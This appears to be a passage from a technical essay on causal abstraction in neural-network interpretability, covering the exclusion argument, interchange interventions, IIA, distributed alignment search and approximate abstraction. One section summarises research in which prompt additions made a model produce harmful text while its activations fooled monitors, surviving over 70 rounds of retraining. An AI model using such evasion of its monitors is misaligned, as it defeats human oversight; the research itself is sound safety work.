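This is a version of Kim's exclusion argument, which was originally about minds. Mental states supervene on physical states, meaning a mental state can't change unless something physical changes too. Suppose mental states are still not identical to physical ones. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and effects don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes. It seems to follow that mental states cause nothing physical. In 2005 Kim wrote that a mental cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains".

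Lawrence Shapiro and Sober answered in 2007 with the interventionist view of causation. To find out whether a mental state has some effect, we change the mental state, keep any common causes fixed, and see whether the effect changes. They thought it was a mistake to keep the underlying physical state fixed as well, because then the mental state couldn't change.

But the standard definition of an intervention, from James Woodward in 2003, seems to require just that. Michael Baumgartner sets out the argument in steps in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010). Here, M is the mental state, P is its physical base and E is the effect.

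- An intervention on M must be independent of any cause of E that doesn't act through M.
- P causes E, and it doesn't do so through M, because the relation between P and M isn't causal.
- M can't change without a change in P, so nothing can change M and be independent of P.
- There is therefore no possible intervention on M with respect to E, and by Woodward's definition M doesn't cause E.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward responded that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. He amended the definition so that an intervention on M may also change M's base. One of his analogies was that nobody would test the effects of total cholesterol by trying to change it while keeping HDL and LDL constant.

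In a later paper, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner agrees that this removes the contradiction, but he doesn't accept the analogy. Total cholesterol is just HDL plus LDL, so the total and its parts aren't competing causes that we could confuse. The philosophers he is arguing with think mental states are something more than their physical bases, and some give mental states causal powers of their own. In that case, a change in P could be responsible for an effect we had credited to M.

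He then compares two causal diagrams, one with an arrow from M to the effect and one without it. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if M changed while P stayed the same, which is impossible, so no experiment could tell them apart. Yet under the amended definition, the diagram with the arrow is always the correct one. Woodward holds that two diagrams that agree about every possible manipulation describe the same causal structure. Baumgartner replies that the arrow is then only a convention for drawing diagrams, and can't be evidence that minds have physical effects.

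I think Baumgartner has the stronger argument about minds, but it doesn't apply to B1. τ defines B1 from h1 and h2, much as total cholesterol is defined from HDL and LDL, and nobody claims that B1 has causal powers beyond theirs. So by Baumgartner's own reasoning, we don't have to hold the neurons fixed while we test B1. Causal abstraction also keeps B1 and its neurons in separate models, so they never appear in the same diagram, where they could compete as causes.

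The exclusion argument has become stronger since then. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, give a version that doesn't assume that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes, or that double causes are rare. They avoid its conclusion by making the link between mental and physical states probabilistic. That wouldn't work for a network, because τ gives exactly one high-level value for each state it covers. But B1 doesn't need a defense against the argument if it is just a summary of its neurons.

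Philosophers also disagree about whether multiple realizability has anything to do with exclusion. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, says that Woodward and others were right to look to interventionism but were distracted by questions about multiple realization. The small network supports him. Of the settings that inputs can produce, two realize "different" but only (0, 0) realizes "same". Setting B1 to "same" can change the answer just as setting it to "different" can, so B1's causal role doesn't depend on its values having several realizers. Having several only creates the risk that they will have different effects.

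### One algorithm in several networks

Two networks can also carry out the same algorithm in different ways. Each then has its own τ, so the requirement about realizers doesn't apply across them, but Kim's point about jade does. A researcher who has found an algorithm in one network needs some reason to expect it in the next. Good performance on the same task isn't reason enough, as the training runs compared by He and colleagues show.

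Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Their definitions fix the low-level variables and let the rules connecting them vary. An implementation of a high-level story is any set of rules that the story correctly abstracts, under some alignment from an allowed class and with at most a given error in the output. Two stories are equivalent if their sets of implementations are the same or nearly the same. The distance between the two sets is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its closest match in the other.

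They also define a story's compression, which is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. In effect, this measures multiple realizability. If the story is the whole network and only one alignment is allowed, there is one implementation and no compression. At the other extreme, if the story gives only the input–output function and any alignment is allowed, every circuit with the right outputs is an implementation and compression is at its maximum.

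Nobody can list all the implementations of a story, so Sun and Toneva sample them. For each of two models, they make a variant by changing or removing parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether the model's activations are closer to its variant's or to the other model's, where "closer" means that a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other with less error. If the models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer.

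They first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. Each model had to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms directly into transformers, the kind of network used for language models, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, but congruity was high only between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

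The next test compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models, on sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so a researcher might be able to study a small model and apply the result to a larger one in the same family. However, two of the smaller Pythia models each scored unexpectedly high against one of the GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

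The evidence is better for the hand-written algorithms than for the language models. The definition of equivalence covers every implementation, but the language model variants were all copies of a known model with some unimportant parts altered. Making variants this way might never produce a very different implementation of the same algorithm. The test could also miss a shared algorithm if the two networks' activations were related nonlinearly.

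Sun and Toneva prove that if two networks have equivalent stories, their activations can't be too different. In the other direction, similar activations guarantee only that the stories are close to within a margin that includes the compression of both. So the more ways there are to implement a story, the less we can conclude from two networks having similar activations.

### Networks that repair themselves

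A single network can also switch from one realizer to another. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B while it was recalling facts. Removing some layers that contributed a lot directly to the answer made little difference, because later layers changed what they did and typically restored about 70% of the original output. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurred even though the model hadn't been trained with parts of it switched off at random, which would encourage it to develop backups.

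A toy example shows the difficulty. Let s be 1 when the right answer is "yes". Unit a copies s, and unit b is ReLU(s − a), so b is active only if a fails to copy s. The output is a + 0.7b, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". When s is 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1. If we set a to 0, b becomes 1 and the output is 0.7, which is still "yes".

Someone who removed a and saw no change might decide that a does nothing, although a normally carries the whole signal. Someone who thought only a could carry the signal would predict "no", and would also be wrong. A coarser variable, "signal present", fixes this by covering both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both settings give "yes", and turning the signal off by setting both units to 0 changes the answer to "no". But if the threshold were 0.8 instead of 0.5, a backup that restores 70% of the output would fall short of it. The two settings would then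 give different answers, and "signal present" would be as ambiguous as total cholesterol.

No input produces (0, 1) in this example, so a story that covers only normal operation doesn't need to include b. But b matters when someone wants to remove an ability from a network by deleting the part responsible for it.

*Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts about AI safety, treats self-repair as one sign of a general problem. It challenges the belief that we can break an AI system into causal parts and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. It argues that if a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states, this approach may have limits that better tools won't remove.

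The series' other main example is an experiment by Bailey and colleagues (2024) on monitors, programs that look for signs of harmful output in a model's activations. They searched for additions to a prompt that would make the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. The researchers then repeatedly retrained a monitor on all the previous attacks and attacked it again, and the attacks kept working for more than 70 rounds.

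The obvious reply is that we were using the wrong variable. If many patterns of activation all lead to harmful text, they are different ways of realizing one high-level state, and a coarser variable should cover them all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) supports this way of thinking. It argues that mechanisms exist at many levels, that no level is uniquely correct, and that we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and intervene.

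This reply seems right to me for self-repair. The backup is part of the network and follows a rule as definite as any other. Self-repair rules out stories that assign a job to one component, but it doesn't prevent causal explanation in general.

The monitors are a harder case. A monitor is a reading rule, and each successful attack found a state that the rule classified as "harmless" but that acted as "harmful", much like the setting (1, 1) in the small network. We could define a coarser variable that avoids every such mistake by counting a state as "harmful" whenever it leads to harmful text. But that definition could never turn out to be wrong, for the same reason that Sofia's causal model couldn't. It would also be useless as a monitor, since we would have to let the model finish and read its output to tell whether a state was harmful. A useful variable needs a reading rule that works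 on the activations alone, including on patterns that nobody has seen before, and 70 rounds of retraining didn't produce one.

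## Testing a story by swapping activations

To test a story on the hand-built network, we had to know which activations of h1 and h2 mean "same" and which mean "different". Nobody knows this for a trained network, but an interchange intervention doesn't require it. A researcher runs the network on an input whose first pair matches and copies the resulting activations. This also rules out settings like (1, 1), because the copied values come from a real input.

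The procedure uses two inputs. The source input supplies the replacement activations, and the base input is the one whose run the researcher alters.

1. Run the network on the source input and record the activations aligned with the variable.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and note the output.
4. Make the same swap in the story, by giving the variable the value it has on the source input while everything else comes from the base input.
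5. Compare the two outputs.

Take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source. The source run gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0. The base run would have h = (1, 0, 0, 0), so overwriting its h1 and h2 with the source values makes all four h units 0. The g units are therefore 0 too, and the output is 0, which means "yes". In the story, B1 is 1 on the source input and B2 is 1 on the base input, so C is 1, which also means "yes".

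The network outputs "no" for each of these inputs when it runs normally. It outputs "yes" only when the swap combines the first pair from one input with the second pair from the other, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's final answer.

Researchers often call this activation patching, but Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the term also covers replacing activations with zeros, random noise or other values that no input produces.

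### Counting the agreements

A single match could be luck, so researchers make many swaps and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the story give the same output:

IIA = (base–source pairs with matching outputs) / (all base–source pairs tested)

The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs. With B1 aligned to h1 and h2, all 256 pairs match and the IIA is 100%. Swapping B1 and B2 together takes two source inputs, which makes 4,096 combinations, and these all match too.

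A wrong alignment can still score well above zero, however. Consider the circuit in which D1 always encodes whether the first pair matches but no later unit uses it, so swapping D1 never changes the output. In half of the source-base pairs, both inputs have the same value of B1, so the story also predicts no change, and D1 gets an IIA of 50%. Aligning B1 with g3, the second-layer unit that a probe would wrongly identify as B1, gives 62.5%, because the output matches the story's prediction in the 128 pairs where nothing should change and in 32 of the other 128. An IIA of 60% or 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong alignment would score on the same pairs.

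*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* used a stricter count. Its experiment tested language inference, where a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Templates produced sentences with many quantifiers and negations, such as the contradictory pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A program can solve these by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, then the whole sentences. Under each story, the network computes one of these intermediate relations, such as the relation between the two object phrases, and uses it to reach the answer.

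The experiment compared BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, with a recurrent network trained from scratch. BERT got 88% of new examples right and the recurrent network 46%. For each network, the researchers took 1,000 examples that it answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap matched the story and at least one swap changed the answer. BERT had sizeable sets for almost every relation, while the recurrent network's were much smaller.

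Probes could decode the relation between the object phrases almost everywhere the researchers looked, but swapping activations worked in only a few places. Swaps worked best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

The story correctly predicts the result of every swap within such a set. But the researchers found the set by looking at those results, so we can't use it to tell whether the story will hold for a new sentence.

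### What a perfect score establishes

An IIA of 100% means that the story correctly predicts the output after every swap in the test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Interpretability at Scale*, that such a score would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one.

Erik, who compares several such tests in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, disagrees. Exact abstraction requires all of the story's variables to have the right values after an intervention, but IIA checks only the output. If a network gives the same output whatever happens inside it, any story with that constant output gets 100% IIA, however many imaginary steps it contains.

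This objection matters little for B1 and B2. They are in the same layer, so swapping one can't disturb the other, and each can change the answer. The objection matters more for longer stories, where one intermediate variable feeds another and an error in the middle might never reach the output.

Swap tests leave gaps even when the intermediate values are right. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines interchange abstraction, a weaker form of constructive abstraction that captures what swaps can check. It is restricted to activations that the network itself produces on some input. So passing a swap test doesn't show that the story holds under other interventions, such as steering, or on inputs unlike those tested.

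A swap also combines activations from two different runs. This is harmless in the hand-built network, because the first pair of one input and the second pair of another always form a valid input. In a trained network, the combined activations may be a state that no input produces. The output can then match the story even though the network doesn't normally reach its answers that way.

### Swaps that should change nothing

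Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called causal scrubbing. The test uses only swaps that leave every value in the story unchanged, and checks whether the network's behaviour also stays the same. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes these swaps as "behavior-preserving resampling interventions".

According to the story, the first pair in the base input (1, 0, 1, 1) matters only in that its items differ. Scrubbing can therefore replace the activations (1, 0) with (0, 1), taken from another input whose first two items differ. The first layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output is still 0.01, a "no". This directly tests the requirement that different realizers of one value have the same effects. If a part of the network is irrelevant according to the story, its replacement activations can come from any input.

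Since the story predicts no change, scrubbing doesn't require running it alongside the network. But scrubbing never switches B1 from "different" to "same", so it doesn't test whether that would flip the answer.

As Erik explains, scrubbing can also be stricter than an ordinary swap. If a unit affects the output by two routes, an ordinary swap sends the same replacement down both. Scrubbing treats the unit as two copies and can take each copy's replacement from a different input. But scrubbing compares outputs averaged over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Erik thinks each test probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

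### Learning which directions to swap

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which activations to swap. Early studies searched for them by trying one group of neurons after another, which is too slow in large networks and can't find a variable that is spread across neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead learns which directions in activation space to swap.

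The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, k. DAS rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates, replaces k of the base input's coordinates with the source input's, and rotates back. The network then carries on from the altered activations. For a single direction r of length 1, this comes to:

new activations = base activations + (r · source activations − r · base activations) × r

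For the two tilted neurons that computed "x1 and x2", the direction for x1 is r = (0.94, −0.34). The base input (0, 1) gives 0 along r and the source input (1, 0) gives 1, so the swap adds r to the base activations. The neurons then have their activations for (1, 1), and the output becomes 1, as the story predicts, although neither input produces an output of 1 by itself.

We knew r because we knew how far the neurons were tilted. DAS starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step:

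- It makes a swap and reads the probability that the network now gives to the story's predicted answer.
- The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is large when the network gives the predicted answer little chance.
- Gradient descent adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with other pairs.

Neither the network nor the story changes during this process. The map is a rotation, so it can't stretch or bend the space of activations. Later researchers have tried maps that can.

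A rotation of a large layer has many adjustable numbers, and some setting of them might produce the predicted answers on the training pairs by chance. The usual safeguard is to hold back some pairs and measure IIA on them once the rotation is fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a three-layer network that had learned the same/different task, with random vectors as the objects. The network answered perfectly, even for objects it hadn't seen in training. In a version with 16 neurons per layer, DAS gave B1 and B2 eight dimensions each in the first layer and reached an IIA of 100%, compared with about 50% for chance. A search through blocks of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60%, and the individual neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. DAS reached only 57% in the second layer and did no better than chance in the third.

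They also tested a story whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. This story gets every answer right too, but its IIA with DAS never exceeded 55%.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. But the object-identity story failed under the same conditions, which suggests that the search couldn't make just any story fit.

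Another of their experiments shows how a perfect score can mislead. A version of BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The story had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and DAS found an alignment for it with 100% IIA. Geiger and colleagues then found that half of the 256 dimensions DAS had chosen could be aligned with the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 98%. The network was therefore storing something closer to the words themselves than to the relation between them. The same check on the same/different network gave an IIA of 51%, so that network does seem to store the relation and not the objects.

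DAS can also seem to find some structure that a network doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that answered at chance. In small networks it couldn't raise the IIA, but the score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They take this as evidence that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. I think the rise in the larger networks is a reason for caution, since language models have very large layers.

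### Comparing prices in Alpaca

With DAS, someone still has to choose k, and trying every value for a layer of several thousand neurons would take far too long. Wu and colleagues removed this step with Boundless DAS, which puts a soft boundary on the rotated coordinates. Coordinates well inside the boundary take their values almost entirely from the source input, while those near the edge do so only partly. Training adjusts the boundary along with the rotation and gradually sharpens the boundary until each coordinate is either inside or outside.

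Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, followed by a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four stories, all of which would solve the task perfectly, and also measured the IIA for each one with a random rotation.

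| What the story's variables record | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |

Without the last column, 70% might pass for partial success. With it, the bottom two stories are only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation, while the top two are 36 to 40 points above. (A score can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.)

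The strongest evidence comes from using the learned rotation in new settings. Wu and colleagues trained one with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, and it worked just as well for $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of 95%. The alignment for the two-limit story still scored 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". A variable for "above the lower limit" should work in all of these settings, while a direction that merely pushes the model towards the word "yes" should fail when the answers change to "True" and "False".

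Their test on an untrained model supports this reading. Boundless DAS found alignments in it with an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% you would get by always giving the most common answer. It could even find directions that made the model favour "dog" and "give" over "yes" and "no". But the IIA fell to 0% in every new setting.

### Comparing methods on the same swaps

Studies that use different models and pairs are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, fixes both in advance and scores different ways of choosing what to swap. It includes only questions the model answers correctly, so the results don't cover how models make mistakes.

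One task is multiple choice. In the story, the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, the benchmark uses pairs of questions that differ in both. Suppose the base question has options labelled A to D and the source question has options labelled P to S, with Q correct. Swapping in the source question's position should make the model answer B, the base question's second letter. Swapping in its letter should make the model answer Q. In another task, the model answers questions about a city's country, continent or language, and swapping the country should not change its answers about the continent.

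These are the IIA scores for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each is an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the researchers swapped | Letter of the answer | Position of the answer | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 48 (54) |
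| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 50 (57) |
| All the activations at that point | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 47 (53) |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On this benchmark, these features did no better than ordinary neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would match the concepts a model uses.

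The first column is the least informative, because copying all the activations reaches 100% in some layer: late in the run, they already contain the answer. The other two columns are harder tests, since a method has to change one variable and leave the rest alone. DAS scores highest in both. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because only DAS uses the story to learn its directions, rather than just to select from a ready-made set.

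*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 by adding a non-linear step to DAS. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that such methods find variables the model actually uses.

The weakest results were for addition, where the variable records whether to carry a 1. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also had little success with a carry, using Boundless DAS on two versions of a model. Swaps gave the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems for one version and 12.5% for the other. The answer should have changed in every problem, so swapping a variable that had no effect would have scored 0% instead of 50%.

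Failures like these don't prove that the variable is absent. Wu and colleagues point out that the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or may be following an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used activation swaps to decide between two stories about how Llama 3.1 answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, so the model might move six steps around the circle from August to reach February. Or it might add 6 to 8 (for August) to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

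They first used DAS to find directions for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition, training a separate set of directions for each task. Each task used 3,584 training pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, with 512 more held back. All the directions came from layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. The directions for the starting value and the amount to add came from just before that layer's main block of neurons, and those for the answer came from just after it.

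| Task | Starting value | Amount to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Each variable takes up at most 16 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The scores on held-out pairs are high for every variable except the two inputs to plain addition. But both stories have a starting month, a number to add and an answer, so the scores don't support one over the other.

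Swapping activations between tasks can test whether the model adds the numbers before converting the sum to a month. If it does, the activations from "6+8=" should turn the answer to any question about months into "February". They often did, and in layer 18 the success rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy on months. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" should make an addition prompt produce 14. The model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if we include cases where it oddly answered 114 instead. If the model tracked only a position on the circle of months, 3 and 15 would be indistinguishable, because both are March. In the swaps, they led to different numbers.

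This is a harder test than using held-out pairs from the same task. DAS learned the month directions without any addition prompts, and nobody had trained it to produce "February" from "6+8=".

The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When it got a month question wrong, swapping the activations from that question into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn a number like 30 into a month.

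Feucht and colleagues then tried an intervention that doesn't depend on pairs of inputs. They chose 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's main block, that write strongly to the directions for the sum. Setting these neurons to 0 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to 0 lowered it only to 86%. This makes it more likely that the network normally uses these directions, not only when someone swaps them.

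Weekdays fit the story less well. With Monday as 1, the sums came out four too high, so Feucht and colleagues renumbered Monday as 5. They based the new numbering on swaps from weekdays into addition. Changing a story to fit the results is risky, but the numbering also predicted swaps in the opposite direction reasonably well, which is a partly independent check. A separate experiment in steering the model worked best with Saturday as 0, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

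These results cover one model, Llama, and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions that count backwards, such as "what month is 4 months before July?", and Llama may answer those differently.

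## When the agreement is only approximate

Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama counts months is one of the better-supported stories about a language model, yet about one in seven swaps of its answer variable didn't give the predicted result. The story therefore fails the exact definition, as it would if only one swap in a million had gone wrong. Simple stories about large networks nearly always fail in this sense, so researchers need to know by how much. To find out, they have to decide how to measure the gap between the predicted and actual results of one intervention, and how to combine the gaps from many interventions into one number.

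### From many gaps to one number

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern keep the two routes of the exact condition, but instead of requiring both to end in the same state, they measure the distance d between the two end states. For an intervention i on an input u:

gap(i, u) = d( τ(Solve(L under i and u)), Solve(H under ω(i) and u) )

The story is an α-approximate abstraction if no allowed intervention, on any input, produces a gap larger than α. Setting α to 0 gives exact abstraction.

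The researcher has to choose d. If a state includes people's gender and height, someone who only needs heights can give gender a weight of zero, so that wrong predictions about gender don't affect d. IIA involves a similar choice, because it compares only the outputs and ignores mistakes in intermediate variables.

The largest gap is a harsh measure, since one freak case can condemn an otherwise good story. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern offer gentler ones for cases where the inputs have known probabilities:

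- Average the gap over inputs, and report the average for the worst intervention.
- Report how often the gap reaches some threshold, again for the worst intervention. This suits people who can live with small errors.
- Average over the different ways of carrying out one high-level intervention as well as over inputs.

The last option deals with interventions like "set the room to 70°F". Someone could do that by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never would, so that case should count for very little.

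Geiger and colleagues put all of these into one general form with three parts: a function that compares two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. In IIA, the function returns 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, the interventions are swaps, and the statistic is the average.

They illustrate the general form with a story about addition that uses only multiples of 10, rounding every number down. For 14 + 27, the true sum is 41, which rounds to 40, but the story adds 10 and 20 to get 30. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and it is exactly right otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, the largest is 10, the median is 0, and 55% of answers are exact. Each of these figures, reported alone, gives a very different impression of how accurate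 the story is.

### When one simplification follows another

Researchers often simplify a network in steps. They might first cut it down to the parts that matter for a task, then describe those parts with a short causal story. Ideally, small errors at each step would guarantee a small error overall.

The total error depends partly on whether the approximation comes before or after the abstraction. If someone starts with a story that is an exact abstraction and replaces it with a simpler story that is always within α of it, the total error is at most α. If they approximate the network first, α measures differences between activations, which τ can magnify. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's bound for this case is kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches a difference. The small same/different network shows how large k can be. Its output is always 0 or 0.01 on ordinary inputs, so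 a replacement that always outputs 0 is off by at most 0.01. But that replacement answers "yes" to every input, which is wrong for half of them.

The choice of distance matters too. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example with two air conditioners and a thermometer, each with a scale from 1 to 100. One simplified model leaves out the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and a further simplification leaves out both air conditioners' effects. The paper compares the models' predictions when both air conditioners are set to 100, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

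The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together, well over twice the sum. The original model gives a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, while the final one does so in about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the combined divergence can be as large as you like, however small the divergence of each step.

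They propose the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two models, draws a result from the chosen model and shows it to a second person. The more the second person learns from the result about how the coin landed, the further apart the models are. The distance runs from 0, when they learn nothing, to 1, when they can tell for certain how it landed. The error of a simplification is the largest distance under any intervention, and Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error of two steps together is never more than the sum of their errors. In the air-conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37.

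Rischel and Weichwald also object to letting researchers choose their own distance between states, because researchers would have to decide how much each high-level variable matters when they have only just invented it. Researchers who already know what the story is for could skip the distance and check whether using the story leads them to choose good actions.

But their own measure has a drawback for neural networks. If the network is deterministic, the input is fixed, and the intervention can be carried out in only one way, then the two results are either identical or completely distinguishable, so the distance is either 0 or 1. This brings back the all-or-nothing judgment that approximation was supposed to avoid.

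### An alignment that agrees 69% of the time

Suppose someone claims that h1, the first unit of the small network, carries B1 by itself. The unit h1 is 1 when the first pair is (1, 0), and 0 otherwise. To test the claim, we swap h1 and leave h2 alone. The second pair doesn't affect whether the network and the story agree, because treating the first pair wrongly flips the answer whatever the second pair is. That leaves 16 equally likely combinations of the base input's first pair and the source input's first pair:

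| Base's first pair | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (1, 1) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (1, 0) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (0, 1) | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |

In the first three rows h2 is 0, so the network treats the pair as different only if the swap sets h1 to 1. The source (0, 1) doesn't do that, even though its items differ. In the last row h2 is 1, so the network treats the pair as different whatever h1 is, and the two sources with matching items fail.

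The claim therefore scores 11 out of 16, or 69%. Swapping a unit that has no effect on the output scores 50%, as the idle variable D1 did, because the base and source have the same value of B1 in 8 of the 16 combinations.

The 69% is the chance that a randomly chosen swap agrees with the story. It doesn't mean that h1 carries 69% of B1, or that the story is true for 69% of inputs. An inert unit gets 50%, so h1 is only three-eighths of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. It gets four of the eight swaps that should change B1 right, and seven of the eight that should leave B1 alone, which is one fewer than the inert unit. No rule could read B1 from h1, because h1 is 0 both for matching pairs and for (0, 1).

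The rule for combining the errors matters here as well. Let the gap be 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't, and count each source pair as a separate intervention:

| Rule for combining the gaps | h1 alone | Inert unit | h1 and h2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over bases, then take the worst source | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average over bases and over sources with the same B1, then take the worst value of B1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
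| Average over everything (1 minus IIA) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first rule gives h1 the same score as an inert unit. The second ranks h1 below the inert unit, because the source (0, 1) fails with three of the four bases. The other two rank h1 above the inert unit. All four rules give the correct alignment a perfect score, so the choice among them matters only when a story is partly wrong, as nearly every story about a real network is.

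The choice of test inputs can change the result just as much. If we leave out the pair (0, 1), h1 agrees with the story in all nine remaining combinations, for a score of 100%. If we leave out (1, 0) instead, h1 is always 0 and scores 5 out of 9, the same as the inert unit.

### Noise or a second mechanism

An ordinary network gives the same result every time someone repeats the same swap, so the failures behind a score of 69% aren't random in the way that measurement errors are. The important question is whether anything predicts them. In the small network, all five failures involve the pair (0, 1), which is the case that h2 handles, so dismissing them as noise would mean missing half of the mechanism.

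In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a story that correctly predicts the results of 70% of swaps is mostly correct or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes, and used DAS to test different stories at each layer. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, stories in which the model had added two of the numbers but not yet the third were only partly accurate. The most accurate of these had it adding the first two numbers before the third.

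One explanation is that a middle layer has computed more of the sum on some inputs than on others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different stories to different inputs. They set a required IIA and, for each story, look for the largest set of inputs on which the story reaches it when those inputs are swapped with one another. They keep the largest of these sets, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs still left over get a trivial story whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. That story is always accurate but explains nothing, so they measure the strength of a combined story by the share of inputs that don't need it.

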